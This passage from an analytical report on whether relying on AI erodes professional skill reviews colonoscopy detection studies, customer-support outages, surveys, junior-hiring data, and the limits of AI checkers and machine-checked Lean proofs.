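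Such an employer could also measure recovery, which none of these experiments did. After the second test, staff would practise without AI for a few weeks and then take a third. The results would help the firm use Gan and Gan's formula to work out how large a reserve it needs. The formula requires the rate of loss and the retraining time, which a 13-minute experiment with fractions can't measure.

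## Doctors and support staff observed after using AI

Several hospitals and one large company have records of how staff who were used to having AI performed without it. The staff were doing their real jobs, often with many years of experience. But they were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may explain a change in their performance.

### What the adenoma detection rate measures

Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which are benign but can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI software can draw a box on the live video around anything that might be a polyp.

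The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a useful measure of deskilling because doctors can do the same procedure with the AI switched off, and many hospitals already track the rate. A laboratory examines the tissue, so doctors can't raise their rate by calling harmless tissue an adenoma. Patients whose doctor has a high rate are also less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, or to die of it.

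Like the number of errors found in review, though, the rate can fall because there was less to find. Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds adenomas in 70% of those patients, for a rate of 28%. If the rate drops to 22.4%, the doctor may now be finding adenomas in only 56% of the patients who have them, or only 32% of patients may have had any.

### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

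In the study mentioned earlier, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that colonoscopists detected less without AI once they were used to having it. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the examination date determined whether the doctor used it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 that doctors did without AI in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

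The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that two other measures did not fall significantly, which it considers hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. One of them, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, is weak evidence against a loss. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are closest to becoming cancer, did stay flat, but the doctors found so few that the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

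### Other explanations for the fall

The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. More of them were men (45%, up from 38%), which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. The fall became slightly larger when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences such as age and sex. Unrecorded differences could still have contributed to it. Zhou notes that the later patients may not all have been assigned at random to be examined with or without AI. If staff had booked the patients most likely to have polyps on AI days, for example, doctors would have had fewer adenomas to find on the other days.

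The earlier period was mostly autumn and the later one mostly winter, and detection might already have been falling. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a group of similar doctors who never received AI.

The doctors may also have been busier in the later period, which might have made them hurry. The 648 later procedures do not include those done with AI, so if AI days and other days were about equally common, the total would have risen from 795 to roughly 1,300. Doctors' hurrying is usually checked by withdrawal time, the time spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, but Budzyń and colleagues did not report it.

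Finally, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less actively. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI. Doctors who are used to seeing a box around each polyp might keep moving their eyes less when the software is off. AI would still have caused the fall, and patients would be just as badly off, but the doctors might recover quickly once they knew they had to search by themselves.

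A fall from any of these causes could also make AI look more useful than it is. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of this gap arose because using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking which trials used doctors who had already worked with AI. At Zhou's hospital, a three-month trial of AI found no benefit, and the unit stopped using it.

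### A Norwegian trial that removed the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six of the doctors had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

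The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after AI compared with before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
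| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean the odds of finding a polyp were the same before and after AI. Both intervals include 1, so neither group changed significantly, but both are also consistent with a real decline. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23% for the experienced doctors, and 0.79 would mean a fall from 31.9% to about 27% for the inexperienced doctors. The trial therefore can't rule out a loss of about 5 percentage points in either group, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

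The inexperienced doctors seem to have improved by more than 4 points, but their odds ratio is close to 1 because it is adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. The three doctors with the lowest rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If every doctor had kept the same rate as before AI, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. AI helped these doctors while they had it, but there is little sign that they learned from it.

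The doctors may even have lost some skill without the figures showing it. Their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make a doctor more likely to find a polyp, and the comparison in the table does not adjust for them. The doctors had also gained about a year and a half of experience between the first and last phases, which could have offset a loss of skill.

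AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection even while they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software, and a few found its sound alerts disturbing. Doctors who paid little attention to the AI would have had little opportunity to become dependent on it, so their results are weaker evidence about what happens to experts who rely on AI every day.

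### Three years of alternating at one centre

Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a single centre for three years. Throughout that time, the doctors did some colonoscopies with AI and some without it. The study compared more than 4,700 procedures, matched so that patients in the two groups had similar recorded characteristics.

According to an editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients got better, including when they worked without AI, while those with lower rates did not change significantly. The editorial calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors, but adds that the research team included developers of AI detection systems. Pedersen and colleagues also caution that doctors can improve over three years for reasons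 unrelated to AI. That improvement could hide some loss of skill.

The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish result as a fall, mainly among less experienced doctors, after they lost access to AI. All of the Polish doctors were experienced, and they were still using AI on other days.

Two other doctors, Henry and East, wrote to the journal with concerns about the serious growths in Okumura's data. Doctors working without AI had found more high-grade adenomas than those with it (4.6% compared with 3.0%) and more invasive cancers (1.8% compared with 0.7%). In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers compared with 16) and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether a doctor saw them. They thought the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching did not capture.

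That is plausible, but it weakens the comparison between the two groups. If more of the patients examined without AI had cancer, more of them may also have had ordinary adenomas, which would make unaided detection look better than it was. But a constant difference of this kind would not hide a decline over the three years, so the trend is more reliable than the comparison. The reply also concedes that the direct effects of AI are difficult to separate from skills the doctors gained by using it, because they alternated between working with and without it throughout.

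There is some evidence that trainees can benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so a few talented trainees could account for the result.

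### Why the colonoscopy studies might disagree

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When doctors worked without AI | Between days with AI | After AI was gone | Between procedures with AI |
| Period | First three months of AI | Separate phases over several years | Three years |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma |
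| Unaided detection | Fell by 6.0 points | No significant change | No decline |

Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish decline may have been temporary. Doctors who still have AI on most days may keep expecting its help on the days they don't, whereas those who have lost it permanently have to adjust. This could explain why the Norwegian doctors did no worse afterwards, but Okumura's doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they did not decline. Perhaps detection falls in the first few months and then recovers as doctors get used to switching. Nobody has followed the same doctors closely enough to find out.

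The choice of measure may matter more, because the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest adenomas. In a trial by Repici and colleagues that Sánchez describes, AI mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less, so doctors who come to rely on AI would probably do so most for small adenomas. Getting worse at finding only the smallest ones would also do less harm, because they rarely become cancerous.

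The Polish centres used Olympus's ENDO-AID software and the Norwegian clinics used Medtronic's GI Genius. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison of several companies' products that found only minor differences, so the choice of product probably explains little.

The studies may not disagree as much as their conclusions suggest. The adjusted odds ratio in Poland was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89, which overlaps the interval for Norway's experienced doctors. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the two results, so chance could account for it. A decline of a few percentage points would be compatible with both studies, but a large, lasting loss would be hard to reconcile with the Norwegian results, at least for doctors who used AI as the Norwegian doctors did.

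### Customer-support agents during outages

Support agents sometimes lose access to their AI without warning. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by text chat for a large software company. The company gradually rolled out an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for less experienced and less skilled agents.

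The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. During major outages, agents finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than they had before they ever used AI. They should have gone back to their old speed if they had only been copying its suggestions. Agents showed little improvement in outages one month after they got the assistant but a clear gain after three months, which suggests that they were learning. Those who had followed the suggestions closely from the start got faster, while those who often ignored them did not.

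These estimates are noisy, and the chats that fell during outages may have been unusual. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could also measure only how long those chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, and a quick answer can be wrong. Newer workers gained the most from the assistant overall and may also have kept the largest gains during outages, but the researchers did not separate the outage results by experience.

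The agents had also never stopped practising. They typed or approved every message themselves and followed only 38% of the suggestions on average. Even when the assistant worked normally, it made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats. AccComp's program did nearly all of the work and left the accountants little to practise on. The assistant dates from 2020, and agents might learn much less from an AI that handled whole conversations.

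The best agents had less to learn from the assistant. The quality of their chats fell slightly once they had it, yet they followed its suggestions more often over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have relied on it too much, because accepting an adequate reply takes less effort than writing a better one.

### A year with cancer specialists

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists as evidence that early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. That study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), relies mainly on what the specialists said about themselves.

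Ehsan and colleagues worked with 42 staff at a North American hospital group that had bought software to plan radiation treatment. A plan has to direct enough radiation at the tumour while sparing healthy tissue. Dosimetrists, who design these plans, had built them by hand before the software began producing a first version for staff to review and adjust. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat with staff in 52 sessions while they worked and explained their thinking.

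With AI, planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, and a senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. A physicist argued for time to practise, but an administrator replied that this would be hard to sell when planning was 15% faster.

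The only test of unaided skill was an informal exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan from scratch. They finished it, but it took longer than it used to. The researchers report no times or scores from before the software arrived, and no group that worked without it. They also ran workshops about skill loss and, during the year, added a feature to the software to discourage people from relying on it too much. Either could have affected what staff did and said. The researchers saw a dosimetrist compare fewer alternatives, which is better evidence than the remarks about intuition. It shows that she was practising less, but doesn't establish that she could no longer make a good plan.

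Some staff found their own ways to keep in practice. One made a plan without the software at least once a week. Another got the team to predict the software's output before running it, with a free coffee for whoever came closest. Ehsan and colleagues did not test whether either habit preserved people's skills.

### Evidence on checking written and analytical work

Observational studies so far show that professionals' unaided performance can fall within months of AI's introduction, but not that it usually does or that the decline lasts. Even the Polish study can't establish that AI was the cause. Of the nine primary studies Sánchez appraised in his review of AI in medical diagnosis, only the Polish one measured how well doctors worked without AI after they had been using it.

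These studies also provide little evidence about lawyers, accountants or programmers who check what an AI has written. Colonoscopists search for something they can see, and a laboratory can confirm what they find within days. A reviewer looking for a flaw in a contract or a financial model may have to reconstruct the reasoning behind it, and there may be no independent test of whether the reviewer was right. The support agents' results concern how fast people answer questions, which is also different from checking an AI's work.

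The radiation planners come closest, because their job had become reviewing plans that software produced. But Ehsan and colleagues did not measure how many faulty plans the planners caught, with or without the software.

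## Surveys, hiring data and the training of new experts

The studies of doctors and support agents each cover a few employers. Payroll records and surveys of what workers believe about their skills cover many more people, but neither measures how well anyone works without AI. Payroll records can still reveal a fall in junior hiring, which could lead to a shortage of experts many years later.

### What workers say about AI and their skills

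*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, recruited them through an online research platform. About 72% of the respondents were under 35. They described 936 tasks they had done with AI. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically, and whether activities such as breaking down the problem or evaluating the answer took more or less effort than without AI. They also rated their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task without it.

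Respondents reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks and generally felt that it took less effort with AI. They were less likely to report thinking critically when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. This doesn't show that trusting AI makes people think less, because they may trust it most on routine tasks that need little thought. Some respondents said they didn't think critically because they were short of time or did not see it as part of their job. Only those who said they did not know enough about the subject to improve the AI's answer were describing a lack of skill.

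Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking, such as checking a source, because people find it hard to observe their own thoughts. They did not test whether anyone's checks caught errors. The survey is therefore evidence about cognitive offloading but can't show whether respondents had become less able to do the work.

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 70% of US nurses, 77% of doctors and 68% of patients were concerned about deskilling. The research firm Ipsos questioned 152 nurses, 203 doctors and 254 patients for the report in March 2026. The published question, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", does not specify whose skills. News reports, including one in Scientific American, often say that the clinicians fear losing their own skills. But most patients have no clinical skills, so respondents could be concerned about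 deskilling without being concerned about their own skills. The survey therefore shows little more than that the concern is widespread.

In the same survey, 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Since 74% were concerned about deskilling, at least 47% held both views. They may have been worried about their colleagues or the future. Nobody tested whether their confidence was justified. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells UpToDate, one of the databases clinicians use to check AI's answers.

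### Confidence and accuracy over six months

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) compared what people said about their abilities with how well they solved problems. They surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, participants rated their own abilities and tried the same four mathematics problems, which they could use ChatGPT to solve. The problems ranged from finding 20% of 150 to maximising a profit under constraints.

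| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI every day | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Said they could solve difficult problems alone | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Said they could check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Correct answers across all four problems | 75% | 76% | 72% |
| Thought their answer to the hardest problem was correct | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Got the hardest problem right | 50% | 47% | 48% |

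The second and third rows are weak evidence of skill loss because the numbers are tiny. The fall from 90% to 73% is a change from 18 people out of 20 to 16 out of 22. The two groups only partly overlapped, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. Hümmer and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and did not test whether chance could explain them.

Accuracy hardly changed, even though people became less confident in their general ability. On the hardest problem, they became much more confident in their answers without getting better at it. That comparison is rough, because the researchers asked only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem whether they thought the answer was correct. (One of the paper's tables puts accuracy on this problem at 13% in the third survey, but the paper's own count is 11 correct answers out of 23.)

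Self-reports are a poor measure of skill partly because people can't count the errors they fail to notice. A reviewer who no longer recognises a type of mistake will find fewer mistakes and may feel more competent as a result. In the month-long study of fake news, some participants believed they were learning from the chatbot, although average accuracy after using it fell. Self-reports can also be too pessimistic. Someone who has just learned how often AI makes subtle mistakes may lose confidence in their checking even as it improves. An employer that relied on a staff survey could therefore miss a real loss of skill or infer one that had not happened.

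### How junior work trains seniors

Beginners in many professions learn to judge work by producing it themselves and having someone more experienced correct it. A junior lawyer drafts contracts and learns from the partner's changes which wording causes trouble. A junior accountant learns what normal books look like by reconciling hundreds of accounts, and can then spot odd entries. A trainee doctor proposes a diagnosis before hearing the senior doctor's and later finds out who was right. A new programmer fixes small bugs and learns from reviewers how a fix in one place can break something elsewhere.

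When junior staff draft contracts or write code, their employer pays for the product and gets their training as a by-product. If AI does the juniors' share, the employer still gets the product but has to arrange and pay for the training separately. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary by a university professor, gives the example of two junior analysts, one writing a memo with AI and the other without it. The memos look the same and the analyst using AI seems more productive, but only the other is developing the skill to recognise a flawed argument ten years later.

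### The Brookings argument about borrowed expertise

Brookings argues that today's productivity gains depend on people who developed their judgement before AI existed. They know what to ask, what a good answer looks like and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong. They learned this by working through cases unaided and making mistakes. Younger workers can now skip that effort, and firms are hiring fewer of them. When these experts retire, Brookings expects their successors to be productive on familiar tasks but much weaker on new or ambiguous ones. In this view, part of the current boom comes at the expense of future productivity.

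One objection is that novices often gain the most from AI, as they did in the study of customer-support agents. Brookings replies that this kind of work is mostly finding and applying answers that somebody already knows. The AI assistant had learned from the company's best agents, so the novices were using other people's expertise. But the management consultants described earlier did about 19 percentage points worse with AI than without it on a task that AI could not solve.

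The consultants' result also counts against part of the argument. They took part in 2023, so nearly all of their training and experience came before generative AI, and many still followed its wrong answer. Brookings says they lacked enough expertise in the subject. If so, training before AI is not enough to protect people from its mistakes.

The argument also depends on how people use AI while they learn. Brookings accepts that an AI tutor could in principle teach better than most human teachers, but says students ask for solutions rather than hints and would abandon a chatbot that refused. Its evidence is the professor's experience with students. A law firm has more control than a professor because it can decide which tools its trainees use and require them to write a first draft without AI.

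Nobody can yet test the prediction about future seniors, because no one who learned a profession entirely with generative AI has had time to become senior. Brookings illustrates the prediction with a new programming language. AI would have little existing code to learn from, so the first work would fall to people who understand programming in depth, and those who had only ever prompted an AI would be of little help. This example assumes that in twenty years AI will still need large amounts of existing code to learn a language, which may not be true.

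### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Better evidence supports the claim that firms are hiring fewer juniors. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.

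They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both had started at 100, they would have ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than decline in the exposed ones.

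The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their work. Total employment at these firms still rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

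Brookings also cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger of 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Firms that adopted generative AI cut junior hiring sharply compared with those that did not, while their senior employment hardly changed. But the two groups of firms may differ in other ways. A firm under pressure to cut costs, for example, might both adopt AI and stop hiring.

### The dispute over the cause

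Economists at Google attributed the fall to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and software companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, may be particularly sensitive to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they control for how much higher rates affect each occupation, and when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

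Remote work is another possible cause. People can do many exposed jobs from home, and firms may hire fewer beginners if they find it harder to train them at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for this too, partly with Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work by occupation. The gap remained, which is evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation. But a control based on occupation can't capture all the differences between firms, such as how well each one trains people who work from home.

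The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the fall. The gap between exposed and less exposed jobs shrinks when they control for the education that an occupation requires. This could mean that something other than AI reduced demand for graduates, or that AI affects graduates most because it is good at what they learn in formal education. The two groups of jobs had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, although by November 2022 the difference was back to roughly its earlier level. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

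Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to the Stanford research institute SIEPR. That is early for generative AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year. AI probably contributes to the gap, because the gap is linked to automation and has grown since then, but nobody has established how much AI contributes.

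Graduate unemployment figures would not be enough to tell whether accountancy is training fewer people. A graduate who can't find a job in accounting may take one in an occupation less exposed to AI, where employment of people this age has grown, so unemployment could stay low.

### A profession that halves its intake

A hypothetical example shows why a fall in hiring can go unnoticed for years. A profession takes in 100 trainees a year. Each trains for ten years, works as an expert for 25 and then retires. Nobody leaves early, so the profession has 1,000 trainees and 2,500 experts. It now halves its intake to 50 a year.

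| Hypothetical, years from today | Trainees | Experts | Experts if intake returns to 100 in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 750 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 15 | 500 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 20 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 35 | 500 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| 45 | 500 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

For ten years, the number of experts does not change, because the people who qualify started before the cut in hiring. After that, 50 people qualify each year and 100 retire, so the profession loses 50 experts a year until it has half as many as before. The number of experts today reflects hiring between 10 and 35 years ago and does not depend on this year's hiring. The stable employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among experienced workers is therefore to be expected at this stage, even if a shortage is coming.

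The profession's total headcount falls by 7% after five years and 14% after ten. But the number of experts hasn't changed by then, so managers may notice only that they are spending less on junior salaries. Anyone who tracked the number of new entrants would see the problem in the first year.

The last column shows what happens if the profession restores its intake as soon as experts start to become scarce. The number of experts still falls for ten years, because the new trainees take that long to qualify. It then stays at 2,000 until the smaller groups reach retirement, and returns to normal only in year 45. To recover sooner, the profession would have to take in more than 100 trainees a year or train them faster.

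Halving the intake is a much larger drop than any in the ADP data. If intake fell by 11%, as young people's employment in the exposed jobs did, the profession would have 4.4% fewer experts in year 20 and eventually 11% fewer. The ADP data also count jobs held by people aged 22 to 25, so they leave out anyone who enters a profession later.

### Employment is not skill

The calculation assumes that everyone who completes ten years becomes an expert. If the profession kept taking in 100 trainees a year but half of them never learned to work without AI, payroll records would still show 2,500 senior staff in year 35, but only 1,250 of them could do the job without it. Hiring data can't show this loss of skill because they record workers' ages and occupations but not what they can do.

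A smaller intake could also get better training. In the example, the profession has 2.5 experts for each trainee today and 5 in year 10, so each trainee could get twice as much of an expert's time. Firms could also choose stronger candidates and give them harder work sooner. But better training depends on whether seniors use the time AI saves them to teach. The models of how skill passes between generations allow for either outcome, and payroll data do not show who teaches whom.

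The data also don't show how many experts a profession will need. If AI takes over more of the work, 1,250 experts might be enough for what remains. If people still need to check the AI's work, the number of experts the profession can spare depends on how much of that checking AI can do reliably.

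## Whether AI can take over the checking

If AI can check work at least as well as people can, it may not matter much that people are losing the ability to do so. There is a good case for this view. Calculators replaced most mental arithmetic without disaster. People who no longer do routine work can develop higher-level skills, and checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Where checking isn't easier, a second AI or a formal proof might do it. An organisation whose AI is very reliable will seldom need a person to take over.

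Human checking is also a low standard for AI to match. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave a set of that year's papers to two separate committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

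### What made calculators safe to depend on

A calculator multiplies two numbers the same way every time, and no supplier changes the method overnight. People also know what errors to expect. It rounds, runs out of digits, and gives a wrong answer if someone presses the wrong key, but a rough estimate exposes most of the serious errors. Because many companies make calculators, a buyer can compare one with another or replace it the same day.

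AI systems mostly lack a fixed function. A supplier can change the model behind a product, and small changes to a question can change the answer. Lange cites a 2023 study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues in which language models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied with the order of the options. Current models may be less sensitive to the order, but unlike calculators, they still have to be tested for this.

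The errors are also harder to predict, because people use the same system for so many tasks. Lange points out that a human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, while an AI system often gives no such sign. Users may also assume that the output of a system with a good record already takes into account whatever they know. A rough estimate also can't show that a contract is missing a clause.

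Several companies sell capable models, so the third condition partly holds. A firm that has built its procedures around one model may still need weeks to switch, and another company's model may have some of the same faults.

A firm can recreate some of these conditions. It can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, keep using the same version, and measure its errors on the firm's own kind of work. But a frozen model goes out of date when the tax rules change, and someone has to judge whether its replacement is any good. The comparison with calculators therefore works best for narrow tools that do repetitive work, such as reading totals from invoices, and much less well for a general assistant.

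### When checking is easier than doing

Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check in a minute that 89 × 97 is correct. Some much harder problems also seem quicker to check than to solve. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Both figures are machine time, and a person could not have checked the proof in 17 hours.

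Checking work can take as much expertise as doing it when there is no formal proof. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians published in February 2026 as a test for AI. AI systems produced confidently worded proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI's newer model did better, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without experts. Models have improved a lot since then, but a reader who can't follow a proof still can't tell whether a fluently written one is correct.

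Omissions are particularly hard to check for. A reviewer can recalculate every figure in a tax report and find nothing wrong even if someone left out a whole step, as happened at AccComp. To notice a missing step, the reviewer has to know it should be there.

### Two checkers that make the same mistakes

A firm whose AI checker misses 10% of errors could add a second checker from another company that also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 10% of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss 1%, but if they miss exactly the same errors, they still miss 10% together.

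Two checkers can miss the same errors even if they have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose a fifth of all errors are hard, and each checker catches all of the easy errors but only half of the hard ones. Each then misses 10% of all errors. Both miss a quarter of the hard errors, or 5% of all errors, which is five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

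| Hypothetical share of errors missed by every checker | Independent mistakes | A fifth of errors are hard | Same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two checkers | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Three checkers | 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% |

Language models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, which is another reason they may fail on the same cases. A firm can measure the overlap by testing both checkers on the same 1,000 known errors. If each misses 100 and their mistakes are independent, about 10 errors will get past both. If 60 do, the second checker adds much less protection than an independent one would.

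Adding a second checker also raises more false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of sound work, independently of the other, together they flag nearly 10% of it. When the checkers disagree, someone has to decide which one is right. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, when asked about a high-profile mathematical result from another OpenAI model, called it "a serious hallucination". Only a mathematician or a formal proof could settle whether that was true.

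A checker is more likely to be independent if it works in a completely different way from the AI. A person can be an independent checker, but not after seeing the AI's verdict, because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated judgments.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the best independent checker. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The checking program follows fixed rules, as a calculator does, and isn't trained on the text that language models learn from, so there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes. If an AI writes a persuasive but invalid proof in Lean, the program rejects it.

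On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by a model it had not released. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

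A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs.

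Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts. Infobae also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results that have no Lean proof, which are the majority.

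When a result has a Lean proof, people have much less to check. In August, OpenAI had published ten other results in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). To find out whether those results are true, a mathematician only needs to check that the ten Lean statements, and the definitions behind them, match the claims in the document, instead of following every argument.

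### What a proof checker leaves to people

Somebody still has to make that comparison, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture, which has gone unproved for centuries, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a faulty definition in the Lean code counted every odd number as prime. The conjecture would then have a one-line proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and someone would have to read the definition to notice that the proof wasn't about primes.

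A valid Lean proof can also leave the written argument unchecked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a faulty argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, and it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the written argument was sound.

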